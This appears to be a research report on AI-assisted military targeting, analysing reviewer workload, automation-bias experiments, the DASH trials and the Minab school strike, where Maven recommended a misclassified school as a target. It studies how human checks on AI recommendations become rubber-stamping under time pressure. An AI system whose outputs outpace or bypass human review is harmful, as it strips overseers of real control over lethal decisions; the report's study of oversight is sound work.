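The Army's work on Maven suggests that procedures can keep up with fairly quick updates. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Developers worked in 90-day cycles that matched the exercise calendar, so officers could change how the unit worked along with the software. When soldiers noticed that a change in the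 weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they and the developers improved it together.

A unit that adopted a new model every 30 days would change models three times between such exercises. CSET also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass a qualifying examination and that units be certified regularly. Those safeguards lose some value if the model changes soon afterward.

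### Where the Maven figures come from

Probasco is the earliest source for both the 20 people and the 1,000 decisions an hour. She reported that the corps had matched the performance of the targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier cell. She based this on interviews with unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise. The comparison does not include the number of targets, shift length or error rate. If the 20 people were the whole team and half of them were off duty at any time, the 28.8 person-minutes would fall to 14.4.

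Later accounts state the result more firmly than the original did. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that 20 people did the work in 2022 that had "required" 2,000 in 2003, although some of those 2,000 may have had little to do with choosing targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the same result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

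Army leaders "hope" to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, in Probasco's words, and that total includes decisions to dismiss a target. Within the month, Army Times described the goal as a possible capability in its headline, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*.

*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

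CSIS calls the first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the campaign as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile unless CSIS means something narrower than targets struck, such as the number of new targets staff could prepare in a day.

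Manson is also the source for the capacity figures in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it used large language models and 5,000 a day with them. An unnamed intelligence official in her book on Maven credits language models with a fivefold increase in speed, so the 5,000 figure may be the same claim restated.

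| Reported rate | What it measures | Person-minutes per target, with 20 people always on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Operation Epic Fury | 84 |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck with the help of AI | 58 |
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck on the first day | 28.8 |
| 5,000 a day | Maven's reported capacity with language models | 5.8 |
| 1,000 an hour | The Army's goal for decisions | 1.2 |

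The number of strikes is a poor guide to how much people had to review, because reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they rejected four targets for every one they approved, the 28.8 person-minutes would drop to less than six per target. But the time per target could also be higher, because planners usually choose many of a campaign's first-day targets weeks or months ahead, when they have far more time. Central Command also almost certainly had more than 20 people working on targets.

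### Reports of how long people actually spend

Cooper said on 11 March 2026 that AI tools could cut processes that once took hours or even days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In the transcript of Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"*, his example was sifting through data, so his statement is compatible with a long human check afterwards. But Craig Jones, who studies modern warfare at Newcastle University, told the programme that militaries were automating targeting decisions that people used to make. Neither said how long one review takes.

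A general told reporters in 2024 that a "target pass" in the Army exercises now took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET. That appears to describe how quickly a target moves along the chain, not how long anyone examines it. Manson gives a more direct account of a review, from an artillery targeter who told her that he was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and GZERO Media does not report how many targets he saw or how often the machine was wrong.

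The most specific figure is about 20 seconds per person, from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had spent that long on each person whom the Lavender system marked as a suspected militant, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. His sources were six anonymous officers. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither account included logs of how long the checks took.

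If the 20-second figure is right, a heavy workload may not explain such short checks. One of the officers said he had handled dozens of targets a day at that pace, but even 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, but an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each of 60 targets. Staff who have plenty of time by the formula can still check very briefly if their commanders ask for no more or they think their own judgement adds nothing. The Lemkin Institute, an advocacy group, argues that 20 seconds cannot satisfy the legal requirement for meaningful control, because the reviewer also has to consider foreseeable changes in the situation.

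The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, heard similar concerns at a hearing on 16 September 2026, months after a US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission put Abraham's article in its record.

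According to the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-affiliated news agency, Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, warned that approval can become a formality when systems produce outputs faster than an operator can assess them, especially if the operator is using several systems at once. In the workload formula, each extra system adds to the arrival rate for the same reviewer, so a manager who looks at one tool at a time could miss the overload.

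The other four witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. None of the five represented the military commands, which are best placed to know how long reviews take.

### The case that AI frees time for judgement

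Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before Maven, targeting staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, which left about 3 per cent for analysis. Stanley recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS quotes both men.

Slower, more manual targeting was not necessarily more careful, because analysts never examined much of the data. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite operator, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's satellite images. Evidence that civilians had moved into a building could easily have been in the images that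 nobody opened. Central Command says that AI does the initial screening so that its analysts can concentrate on verification and higher-level analysis.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco apply this reasoning to the planning of air strikes, which takes 72 hours. The software they propose does not yet exist, but they estimate that it could cut the time for assigning aircraft and weapons to targets from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including time for people to review and revise the plan. The software would then write the orders, and staff would only need to check and approve them. It could also make late changes easier. Planners now lock the target list 36 hours before the strikes because moving one aircraft can disrupt the rest of the plan.

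Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI division, became Central Command's first AI adviser in April 2023 (CENTCOM, 2023). In an October 2026 interview, he similarly said that the speed of AI should create more opportunity for human judgement rather than replace it, according to the Young Journalists Club. He wanted people to be able to follow the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before making a decision.

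Moore also founded an AI company, Lovelace AI, so he has a commercial interest as well as expertise (Potomac Officers Club, *Lovelace AI Founder Andrew Moore to Assist US Central Command*). The Iranian agency is hostile to the US military and its account is second-hand, but it has little reason to invent a remark that makes military AI sound useful.

The agency reports that Moore described in November how this speed can mislead people. An analyst suspects a house because a black pickup truck is parked nearby, and asks an AI system for supporting evidence. Within seconds it returns 15,000 items that seem to fit, but the house may still be the wrong target. Reading them all at one second each would take more than four hours. Software that gathers evidence faster can therefore make a proper check take longer, unless it also searches for evidence against the analyst's theory and shows which items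 come from the same source.

Outside targeting, faster software can free time. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent that cut a reporting task for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The Army captain whose team built it said this gave officials more time to coordinate their response. That is plausible, because writing up incidents faster does not make them more frequent. In targeting, however, a commander who receives targets faster can ask for more of them, which could use up the time saved.

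### More checking or more targets

Both sides agree that the software saves time. Whether it leaves more time for review depends on what commanders do with the time saved, and Cukor's estimate gives a rough idea of how much there is to divide:

analysis time per target = reviewers × minutes on duty × share of time spent on analysis ÷ targets

If software took over all the gathering, the share of staff time spent on analysis would rise from 3 to 100 per cent, and the same staff would have 33 times as long to analyse each target. With ten times as many targets, they would still have about three times as long for each. With 50 times as many, the combined effect of the tenfold and fivefold gains that people claim for computer vision and language models, they would have a third less time for each than before.

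Cutting staff uses up the saved time in the same way. Three per cent of 2,000 people's time equals the time of 60 full-time analysts. A team of 20 full-time analysts would have only a third as much time for each target, even if the number of targets stayed the same.

This calculation is crude because Cukor was speaking loosely about analysts in general, and many of the 2,000 people in 2003 probably never analysed a target. It also treats gathering and checking as separate tasks, although someone who copies coordinates from one system to another may notice that they don't match.

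Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may cross-check less because they assume the software has already done it, and that leaders impressed by fast results may underestimate the people and time a difficult judgement needs. Yet they list both smaller staffs and more attention to oversight among the benefits of AI. A commander could have both if the software saves enough work, but would have to choose whether each saved hour goes to reducing staff or lengthening reviews.

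Some military writers expect forces to use the time saved by AI tools to operate faster. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that a human who has to approve each step at the tempo of recent US operations becomes a "bottleneck". According to the article, commanders now supervise and can intervene, but can no longer meaningfully originate every decision. If commanders see the reviewer this way, they will probably treat a longer check as a delay to remove.

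A law could prevent commanders from spending all the saved time on more targets. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that three House members, from both parties, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This would in effect set a minimum time for each check, regardless of the software version. If verification took 30 person-minutes, 1,000 targets a day would give 20 people a workload of 1.04, or 4% more than they could manage. The commander would then need more reviewers or fewer targets.

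Maven may already hold many of the records that would show where the time goes, because it carries each target from the analyst to the decision-maker and then to the firing unit. The most useful ones would be:

- the times at which each target appeared, a reviewer opened it and somebody approved or rejected it
- the sources that the reviewer opened
- the software version in use
- the number of reviewers on duty each hour and the other systems they were watching

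If commanders use the saved time for checking, reviewers will take longer over each target and open more sources after a new version arrives. If they use it to process more targets, each reviewer will handle more of them and spend the same time or less on each. The rejection rate would help interpret both patterns, since a reviewer who approves 200 targets in a row, taking only seconds over each, is probably not examining them, however good the software is. Even a complete log could show that a target stayed open on a screen for ten minutes, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake in it.

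## Do operators catch wrong advice when time is short or the tool is new?

Reviewers can check an output more effectively in ten minutes if they already know the tool's usual mistakes. After a year of use, a reviewer might know that the tool mistakes water tankers for missile launchers, and would check for that first. A reviewer who received the tool last week has to search the whole image or guess where to look.

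A reviewer can therefore miss a mistake because the check was too short or because the tool was new. A new version makes some of a reviewer's knowledge outdated, even when the workload is light. Rapid fielding directly makes tools less familiar to reviewers, but it shortens their checks only if it adds to their workload.

### What a shorter check costs

In many tasks, people's accuracy rises quickly at first as they spend longer on a decision, and then levels off. A simple formula for a reviewer looking at one wrong output is

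chance of catching the mistake = ceiling × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time spent on the check. The ceiling is the chance of catching the mistake with unlimited time, which is below 100 per cent because some mistakes leave no trace the reviewer can see. τ (tau) is the time a reviewer needs to get about 63 per cent of the way to the ceiling. Knowing how a tool fails should shorten τ, because the reviewer looks in the right places first.

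Suppose the ceiling is 90 per cent, and τ is five minutes for a reviewer who knows the tool and ten for one who doesn't.

| Length of check | Chance of catching the mistake, familiar tool | Chance of catching the mistake, new tool |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 90% | 86% |
| 20 minutes | 88% | 78% |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 16% |
| 1 minute | 16% | 9% |

With the familiar tool, cutting the check from 30 minutes to 20 lowers the share of mistakes the reviewer catches by between one and two percentage points. Cutting it from two minutes to one lowers that share by 13 points, to little more than half of what it was. With the new tool, either cut lowers it by about eight points. A commander who has safely shortened reviews of a familiar tool could therefore let many more mistakes through by keeping them short after an update.

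The numbers are only illustrative. A real τ would vary with the kind of mistake, and some mistakes are obvious at a glance.

### Experiments with a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) paid people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following written rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine in about 60 per cent of cases, a second-best one in 20 per cent and a wrong one in 20 per cent. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer set to a recommended 60 seconds per alien. Some saw the AI system's advice at once, and others had to give their own answer first.

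| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| No advice: score | 66% | 51% |
| Advice first: score | 77% | 74% |
| Advice first: time per alien | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Advice first: followed wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first: score | 79% | 76% |
| Own answer first: time per alien | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Own answer first: followed wrong or second-best advice | 36% | 44% |

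When the advice came first, the timer made people much more likely to follow poor advice. Yet their average score fell by only three points, compared with 15 for people without advice, because the advice was usually good and following it saved time. A unit that tracked only average accuracy would not notice that its hurried reviewers had become much worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

The 59 per cent figure overstates how gullible people were, because about half the poor advice was a medicine that would have worked. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer, and the timer had no significant effect on how often they followed poor advice. People who had already worked with the timer stayed fast when it was removed. If reviewers in a military unit behave the same way, they could keep making brief checks after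 the surge that led to them has ended.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants worked alone first, and two weeks later they repeated the task with software that was substantially wrong on about half the images. They had a ten-second limit on half the images in each round.

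The software led participants to abandon a correct judgement equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7 per cent) in each condition. In those cases the average error was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without. Each average comes from only 19 widely varying cases, so chance could explain the difference. There is better evidence that the limit increased reliance on the software. Participants moved about 54 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the software's under the limit, compared with 48 per cent without it.

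The software helped overall here too. When participants used it under time pressure, their average error was 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 points without the software or time pressure. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because everyone saw the images without the software first.

Studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI, so *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure that reliance, overstates the evidence for an increase when it calls it "robust". Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting results, including a study in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues describe another study in which people who had already given an answer usually relied less on AI advice if they had less time to reconsider. One possible explanation, which would fit most of these results, is that hurried people keep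 whichever answer they already have, including the tool's if it came first.

### Experience of the work and experience of the tool

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating for the risk of cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

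These figures overstate how much harm the wrong suggestions did because they compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. The opening run of correct suggestions is most relevant to fielding because a new version that works well in its first week can earn users' trust before they encounter the conditions in which it fails.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, with and without a real software product. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm. Without the software, the three trainees were certain that these vessels were healthy in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only seven. The three most experienced radiologists were certain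 in 19 of 30 readings either way.

The software also cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds and helped the trainees find 100 per cent of the aneurysms, up from 69 per cent. Many of the radiologists assumed that the maker had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might overlook. Kim and colleagues designed their study around false alarms, so it gives little evidence on whether that confidence was safe.

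In both radiology studies, experience means years of reading scans, which a software update does not take away. A targeting officer who can recognize a missile launcher will still recognize one after an update, but may no longer know where the software goes wrong. Neither study varied that knowledge. Rosbach and colleagues come closest to testing time pressure and familiarity together, and they found that pathologists with longer careers relied less on the software. But they recorded experience rather than varying it, and they measured experience of pathology, not of the tool. Experiments that vary both the time for a check and people's knowledge of a tool's failures are hard to find, so nobody can say with confidence whether the effects of time pressure and unfamiliarity simply add up or, as in the table above, make each other worse.

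People may not learn a tool's failures just by using it. In the alien experiment, people who followed a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do the same in the last ten. Nobody told them during the main task which answers were wrong. Similarly, many military users may never learn what was really at the place they approved.

### Friendly or hostile aircraft

Two surveys used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

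People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginner's overconfidence, in which people with a little knowledge trust AI too much until they learn more about its limits.

The data do not fully support that interpretation. The percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower figure could reflect either better judgement or stubbornness. Few people were at the upper end of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both test questions about AI correctly. The survey also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds combined less time with more obscured pictures.

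In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public group. Both estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

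The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. If trained officers do use such information, an honest label on a hastily fielded tool might make them more careful. But labels may not be enough, since *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

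Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but concede that they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so much of what looks like automation bias among the public may be a sensible response to not knowing the answer. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this. Background in AI made no significant difference in the adjusted comparison, which also counts against the pattern that Horowitz and Kahn reported.

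### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with its battle managers in a series of trials called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second trial, in summer 2025, seven developer teams had about two weeks to build software that matches weapons to targets. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all the software's plans were usable. Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the trials, gave the example of a plan that chose a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud.

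A crew that checked all ten plans would finish sooner than the crew without software only if each check took less than about 95 seconds. If it checked just the two or three most promising plans, it could spend several minutes on each and still finish sooner. The article does not report how many of the software's plans or the crews' own plans were faulty, or how often the crews caught a bad one. The trial therefore shows that the software is fast and that its plans need review, but it does not measure how well the crews reviewed them.

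Claude also said that "there's just not enough time to build in the checks and balances", referring to the developers, who had two weeks to write the software. His remark is evidence that fast development can leave more mistakes for operators to catch. The cloud example suggests that operators with relevant knowledge would catch them, since anyone who knows how heat-seeking weapons work could spot that mistake in a tool they had never used before.

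### Rejected good advice and rare mistakes

Operators can also reject good advice, as the crew of the Vincennes did when it disregarded accurate data from its own combat system. The War Zone mentions a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that this was far more common than accepting wrong advice. But their count appears to include people who already had the right answer and kept it, so the true rate of rejection is probably much lower. About half of the cadets' 516 trials must have come with correct advice, and the paper counts 229 rejections of it. Cadets who got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right can't have disagreed with correct advice nearly that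 often.

Reviewers who are quick to reject will catch more mistakes and throw out more good advice. Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones will stop 16 bad recommendations and 98 good ones, so about six out of seven rejections will be mistaken. Rejecting this readily may still be worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about six times as bad as a lost or delayed target, but a commander who hears mostly about the mistaken rejections will be tempted to ask for fewer objections.

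Reviewers tend to become less suspicious when mistakes are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Similarly, a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people followed more wrong advice from automated systems that were consistently accurate than from those whose accuracy varied.

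A more accurate tool can be safer even if reviewers relax and miss a larger share of its errors. If a new version is wrong in 1 per cent of cases instead of 10, and reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors instead of 70, undetected errors fall from 3 per cent of outputs to 0.6 per cent. The danger is greater when conditions change and a tool that users have come to trust begins to fail often.

Real mistakes are rare, which is also a reason to doubt that the experiments with AI advice apply directly to fielded tools. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the advice or images in those experiments involved some kind of error. No military would knowingly keep a targeting tool that was wrong that often, and reviewers of a much more accurate tool would probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

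### From volunteers to combat crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect soldiers to perform differently at identifying aircraft. The later results from West Point weaken that defence. Trained people also did better in a civilian study, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), in which tutors judging teaching decisions were wrong in 66 per cent of cases where an AI label was wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for online volunteers. Surveys of the public may therefore exaggerate how easily a wrong recommendation would sway a professional, although the tutors' error rate was still high.

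Cadets are a better sample than the public, but they are students in their early twenties who answered a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, which they received for finishing regardless of how many aircraft they got right. Higher stakes might make people more careful. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes an experiment with 853 participants in which people were more likely to override AI advice, and to answer correctly, when money depended on the result. Combat raises the stakes much further but also brings fear and exhaustion, which none of these experiments tried to reproduce.

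Both aircraft surveys asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice. An operator whose screen already marks a building as hostile has no earlier answer to defend, so the surveys may understate how often such an operator would accept wrong advice. The surveys also could not measure how often people overlook something because the tool failed to flag it.

Participants worked alone, whereas crew members have colleagues, a commander and orders. A colleague might catch what one reviewer misses, but orders can require people to accept a tool's output more readily than its accuracy justifies. The resulting mistakes come from policy rather than individual bias. Kahn and colleagues make this argument about Israel's Lavender system. They think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its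 commanders had chosen to accept.

### Which remedies have worked in tests

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice has the clearest measured benefit under time pressure. With a timer in the main alien experiment, it cut the share of poor advice that people followed from 59 to 44 per cent, but added 14 seconds, or about a third, to each case. Without the timer, it made no significant difference to how much poor advice they followed. A further analysis by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that the benefit depends on how much people rely on the AI system. On hard puzzles, deciding first raised the scores of people who relied heavily on it from 55 to 70 per cent. Others scored about the same either way but worked faster when they saw the advice first.

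Targeting staff could use this method for part of their work, by saying what an image shows before they see the tool's label. But they can't independently judge the thousands of images the tool has already discarded, and spending a third more time per case would require a third more reviewers for the same number of targets.

Minimum review times have weaker support. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people with more time relied less on an AI system's suggestion and more on their own knowledge. They cite another in which clinicians spent longer on the cases where the AI advice was wrong and still did worse on them than on the others. Reviewers who have learned to work fast may also just wait until the minimum time is up, like the people in the first alien experiment who kept up their pace after the timer was gone. A minimum at least rules out checks of a minute or less, where the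 curve is steepest. It should also be longer for new versions. If an update doubles τ, as in the example above, a reviewer needs 40 minutes to do as well as they previously did in 20.

Some experimental evidence supports training operators on a tool's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed the system's faults. Those who had seen a few wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's later advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. The sample is very small, but the idea fits what British investigators said about the Patriot crew in 2003, that their training had neglected false alarms.

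Frequent updates make this training harder to provide because instructors can't teach a version's failures until someone has found them. A few days of testing can reveal the common failures, but a rare one that takes months to find won't be in the course before the next model arrives. Lessons about older versions may still help if they teach operators to check the system's advice, but they could mislead operators who expect the new model to fail in the same situations.

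Seeded errors can show how often reviewers catch mistakes, if a unit plants enough of them, and can also keep reviewers alert. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare objects, and most failed. Short practice sessions helped when the objects appeared often and people learned at once whether they were right. The benefit carried over into the next stretch of ordinary searching, when the objects were rare again and people got no feedback. People improved because they became more willing to report an object rather than better at telling whether one was there, so a unit that copies the method should also expect more false alarms.

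These volunteers were looking for familiar objects in a laboratory. Planted mistakes are useful only if they resemble the ones a tool really makes, which is hardest to arrange in the first weeks of a new version. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and a screener who reports one learns immediately that it was a test. Anyone running a similar test on a targeting system would have to ensure that a planted target the reviewer misses can never reach a firing unit.

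## What does the strike on the Minab school show?

The experiments on operator review used invented targets and staged errors. In Minab, a city in southern Iran, real reviewers failed to catch a wrong target, and US missiles destroyed a primary school on the first day of the war. Staff had prepared the target list with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Officials have told journalists much about how the mistake went unnoticed through so many checks, but the Pentagon has not published its findings.

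### The attack and the inquiries

The strike took place on Saturday, 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. The provincial governor said the school was struck at about 10:45. But in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a father who lost two sons said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile struck.

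The attack hit at least five buildings in a compound that the school shared with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school's grounds, according to a September Bloomberg investigation relayed by NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The Associated Press could not confirm how many hit the school itself. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* pointed out that the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

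Counts of the dead differ, and most come from Iranian authorities. State media reported about 150 deaths the day after the strike and later 168, according to the Associated Press. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) cites state media for at least 168 children and 14 teachers, which would total at least 182. The New York Times cited Iranian officials for at least 175. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The best-documented count is from Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, which identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168.

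The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with US strikes, but about four months after the attack President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us."

The Pentagon's full investigation began in March. By mid-October it had been nearly complete for several months, and senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still under way. It said the same after the elections, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, and no news of a release had appeared by early December.

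Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release the report. The House version would require release within 30 days of the investigation's completion, so it would have no effect while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

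The reported causes so far come mainly from unnamed officials. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Some were involved in the inquiry, but others may have had reasons to blame the software, the schedule or the staff cuts.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show a wall between the two since 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Washington Post. An image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. The Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* notes that the school also had a website and a label on Google Maps.

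The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database of potential targets that US planners work from. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current, and in 2026 the Minab entry still described an IRGC facility. If somebody had corrected it when the school moved in, the strike would probably not have happened, because every later step relied on that entry. No other single correction looks as likely to have prevented it, but a missile aimed at the base could still have harmed children on the other side of the wall.

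Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports a different reason for the strike. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. If new intelligence prompted the strike, the old database entry mattered less than Bloomberg's sources believe.

An analyst had noticed the change in 2019. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, while accounts of Bloomberg's investigation mention only changes to the site. According to Bloomberg, the note went into a system that was not connected to the main database. Someone had therefore noticed the error, but it was still uncorrected seven years later, when the missiles struck. At Dhahran in 1991, too, people had known about the fault before the attack, but the correction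 had not reached those who needed it.

A link between the two systems would have delivered the note, but somebody would still have had to act on it. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. A link would probably have stopped the strike only if it had blocked the target until somebody resolved the contradiction.

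According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June that the planners had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the same pitch and painted walls as the 2018 image. The planners' image may have been older or less sharp than reported, or they may have looked at it expecting to see a base. If they saw what they expected, a newer image might not have helped.

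The order for an overwhelming opening attack left little time to recheck targets. After talks with Iran collapsed, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which draws partly on Bloomberg. Three people who know the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may have missed their usual update. On a slower schedule, a routine update might have identified the school.

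More time alone would have improved the school's chances, but probably not by enough. Nobody had corrected the record in calmer years, and reviewers who are sure of a record have little reason to spend extra time on it. Even the compressed schedule, with days to cover about 1,000 targets, left time to check a public map.

Maven helped planners work at that pace. Two people told The Washington Post that pairing Maven with Anthropic's Claude was turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that the school was entered into the system under its old classification, and that the system then recommended it as a target for the first day.

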